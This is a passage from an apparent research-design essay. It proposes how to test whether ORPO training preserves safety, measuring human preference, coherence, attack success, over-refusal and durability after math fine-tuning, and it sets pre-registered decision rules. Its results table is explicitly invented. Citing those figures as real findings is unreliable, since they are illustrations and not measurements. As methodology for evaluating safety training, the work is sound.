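The human ratings can correct the judge's average error. Suppose the judge picks ORPO's answer in 54% of 5,000 comparisons. On the subset that people also rated, the judge picks ORPO's answer 55% of the time and people pick it 51% of the time. The judge therefore overstates ORPO's win rate by 4 points, and subtracting those from 54% gives a corrected win rate of 50%.

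The measurements also need testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and includes cases with a known effect. Researchers could likewise compare two sets of answers from the same ORPO model. They could also insert contradictory advice into 100 good answers to see whether the raters and automatic tests detect it.

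### A second test after further training

Every final model would then get ordinary SFT, with identical settings, on 800,000 tokens of GSM8K math problems, the largest amount that Vennemeyer and colleagues used. None of this data would concern safety. This step would test whether refusals learned through ORPO survive later training.

Researchers should measure refusals at several points and compare models at the same math accuracy. Otherwise, a model's refusals could seem unusually durable only because it learned little math. Researchers should also repeat the over-refusal test.

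### What would count as better or worse

Before training starts, the researchers should publish their decision rules, including how large a drop in coherence or safety they would accept. A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that two methods are equally good, because a small, noisy experiment will rarely detect a difference even if one exists.

Reasonable limits would be 5 percentage points for human preference, 3 for incoherent answers, 3 for attack success, 5 for over-refusal, and 5 for attack success after the math training. These are value judgments. A company whose users ask about dangerous chemicals might accept no more than 1 point on attack success.

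ORPO would then receive one of these verdicts against each competitor:

- **As good:** on all five measures, the 95% confidence interval rules out a loss larger than the limit. It is also *cheaper* if it uses at least 20% less computation, including tuning.
- **Better:** ORPO is as good on all five measures, and on at least one it has a gain as large as the limit, with a 99% interval that excludes zero.
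- **Worse:** on at least one measure, the whole 99% interval lies beyond the limit.
- **Unresolved:** anything else.

The experiment uses stricter 99% intervals because five measures give five chances of a false alarm. But ORPO must pass all five tests to be judged "as good", so it could fail even if it really were equal. If it had an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, its chance of passing all five would be only 33%. With a 95% chance on each, it would be 77%. For human preference, reaching 95% takes about 1,300 comparisons against each competitor, up from about 800.

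The following numbers are invented. They compare ORPO with SFT followed by the penalty alone, using the mixed data and averaging over four base models. A negative loss means ORPO did better. For human preference, the loss is how far the preference for ORPO falls below 50%.

| Measure | ORPO | SFT then penalty | ORPO's loss (95% interval) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4 (−1.5 to 4.3) | 5 |
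| Incoherent answers | 4.1% | 4.9% | −0.8 (−2.5 to 0.9) | 3 |
| Attack success | 13.8% | 16.4% | −2.6 (−4.1 to −1.1) | 3 |
| Over-refusal | 25.7% | 17.2% | 8.5 (6.3 to 10.7) | 5 |
| Attack success after math training | 22.0% | 23.1% | −1.1 (−3.8 to 1.6) | 5 |

Under the rules, ORPO is worse, because the 99% interval for the increase in over-refusal runs from 5.6 to 11.4 points, entirely above the limit of 5. ORPO would answer two or three fewer of every 100 disguised harmful requests, but it would refuse eight or nine more of every 100 harmless requests that look suspicious. A paper that left out over-refusal could report that ORPO was safer and almost as popular.

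If ORPO's over-refusal rate had been 18%, it would have passed all five tests. Whether it also took less compute to train would depend on whether it needed one or two passes through the data.

Researchers should also apply the rules to each base model separately, even though this widens the intervals, because an average could hide that a method works at 8 billion parameters but fails at 30 billion. If a result is unresolved, they could add five more seeds, but only if they planned this in advance and use wider intervals to account for the second look at the data.

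### A smaller version

A useful first experiment could leave out PPO and use only two 8-billion-parameter models and the mixed data. The four remaining kinds of training would each need 24 tuning trials and five final runs on each model, or 232 runs in all. At the speeds Hong and colleagues measured for ORPO and DPO, these runs would take roughly 5,600 hours on a single A100, or less if the tuning trials shared SFT models. Under the same assumptions as before, the experiment would detect a difference in attack success of about 2.6 points. It could therefore show whether merging the two stages makes a model noticeably less safe, but not whether ORPO can match a well-tuned PPO pipeline.
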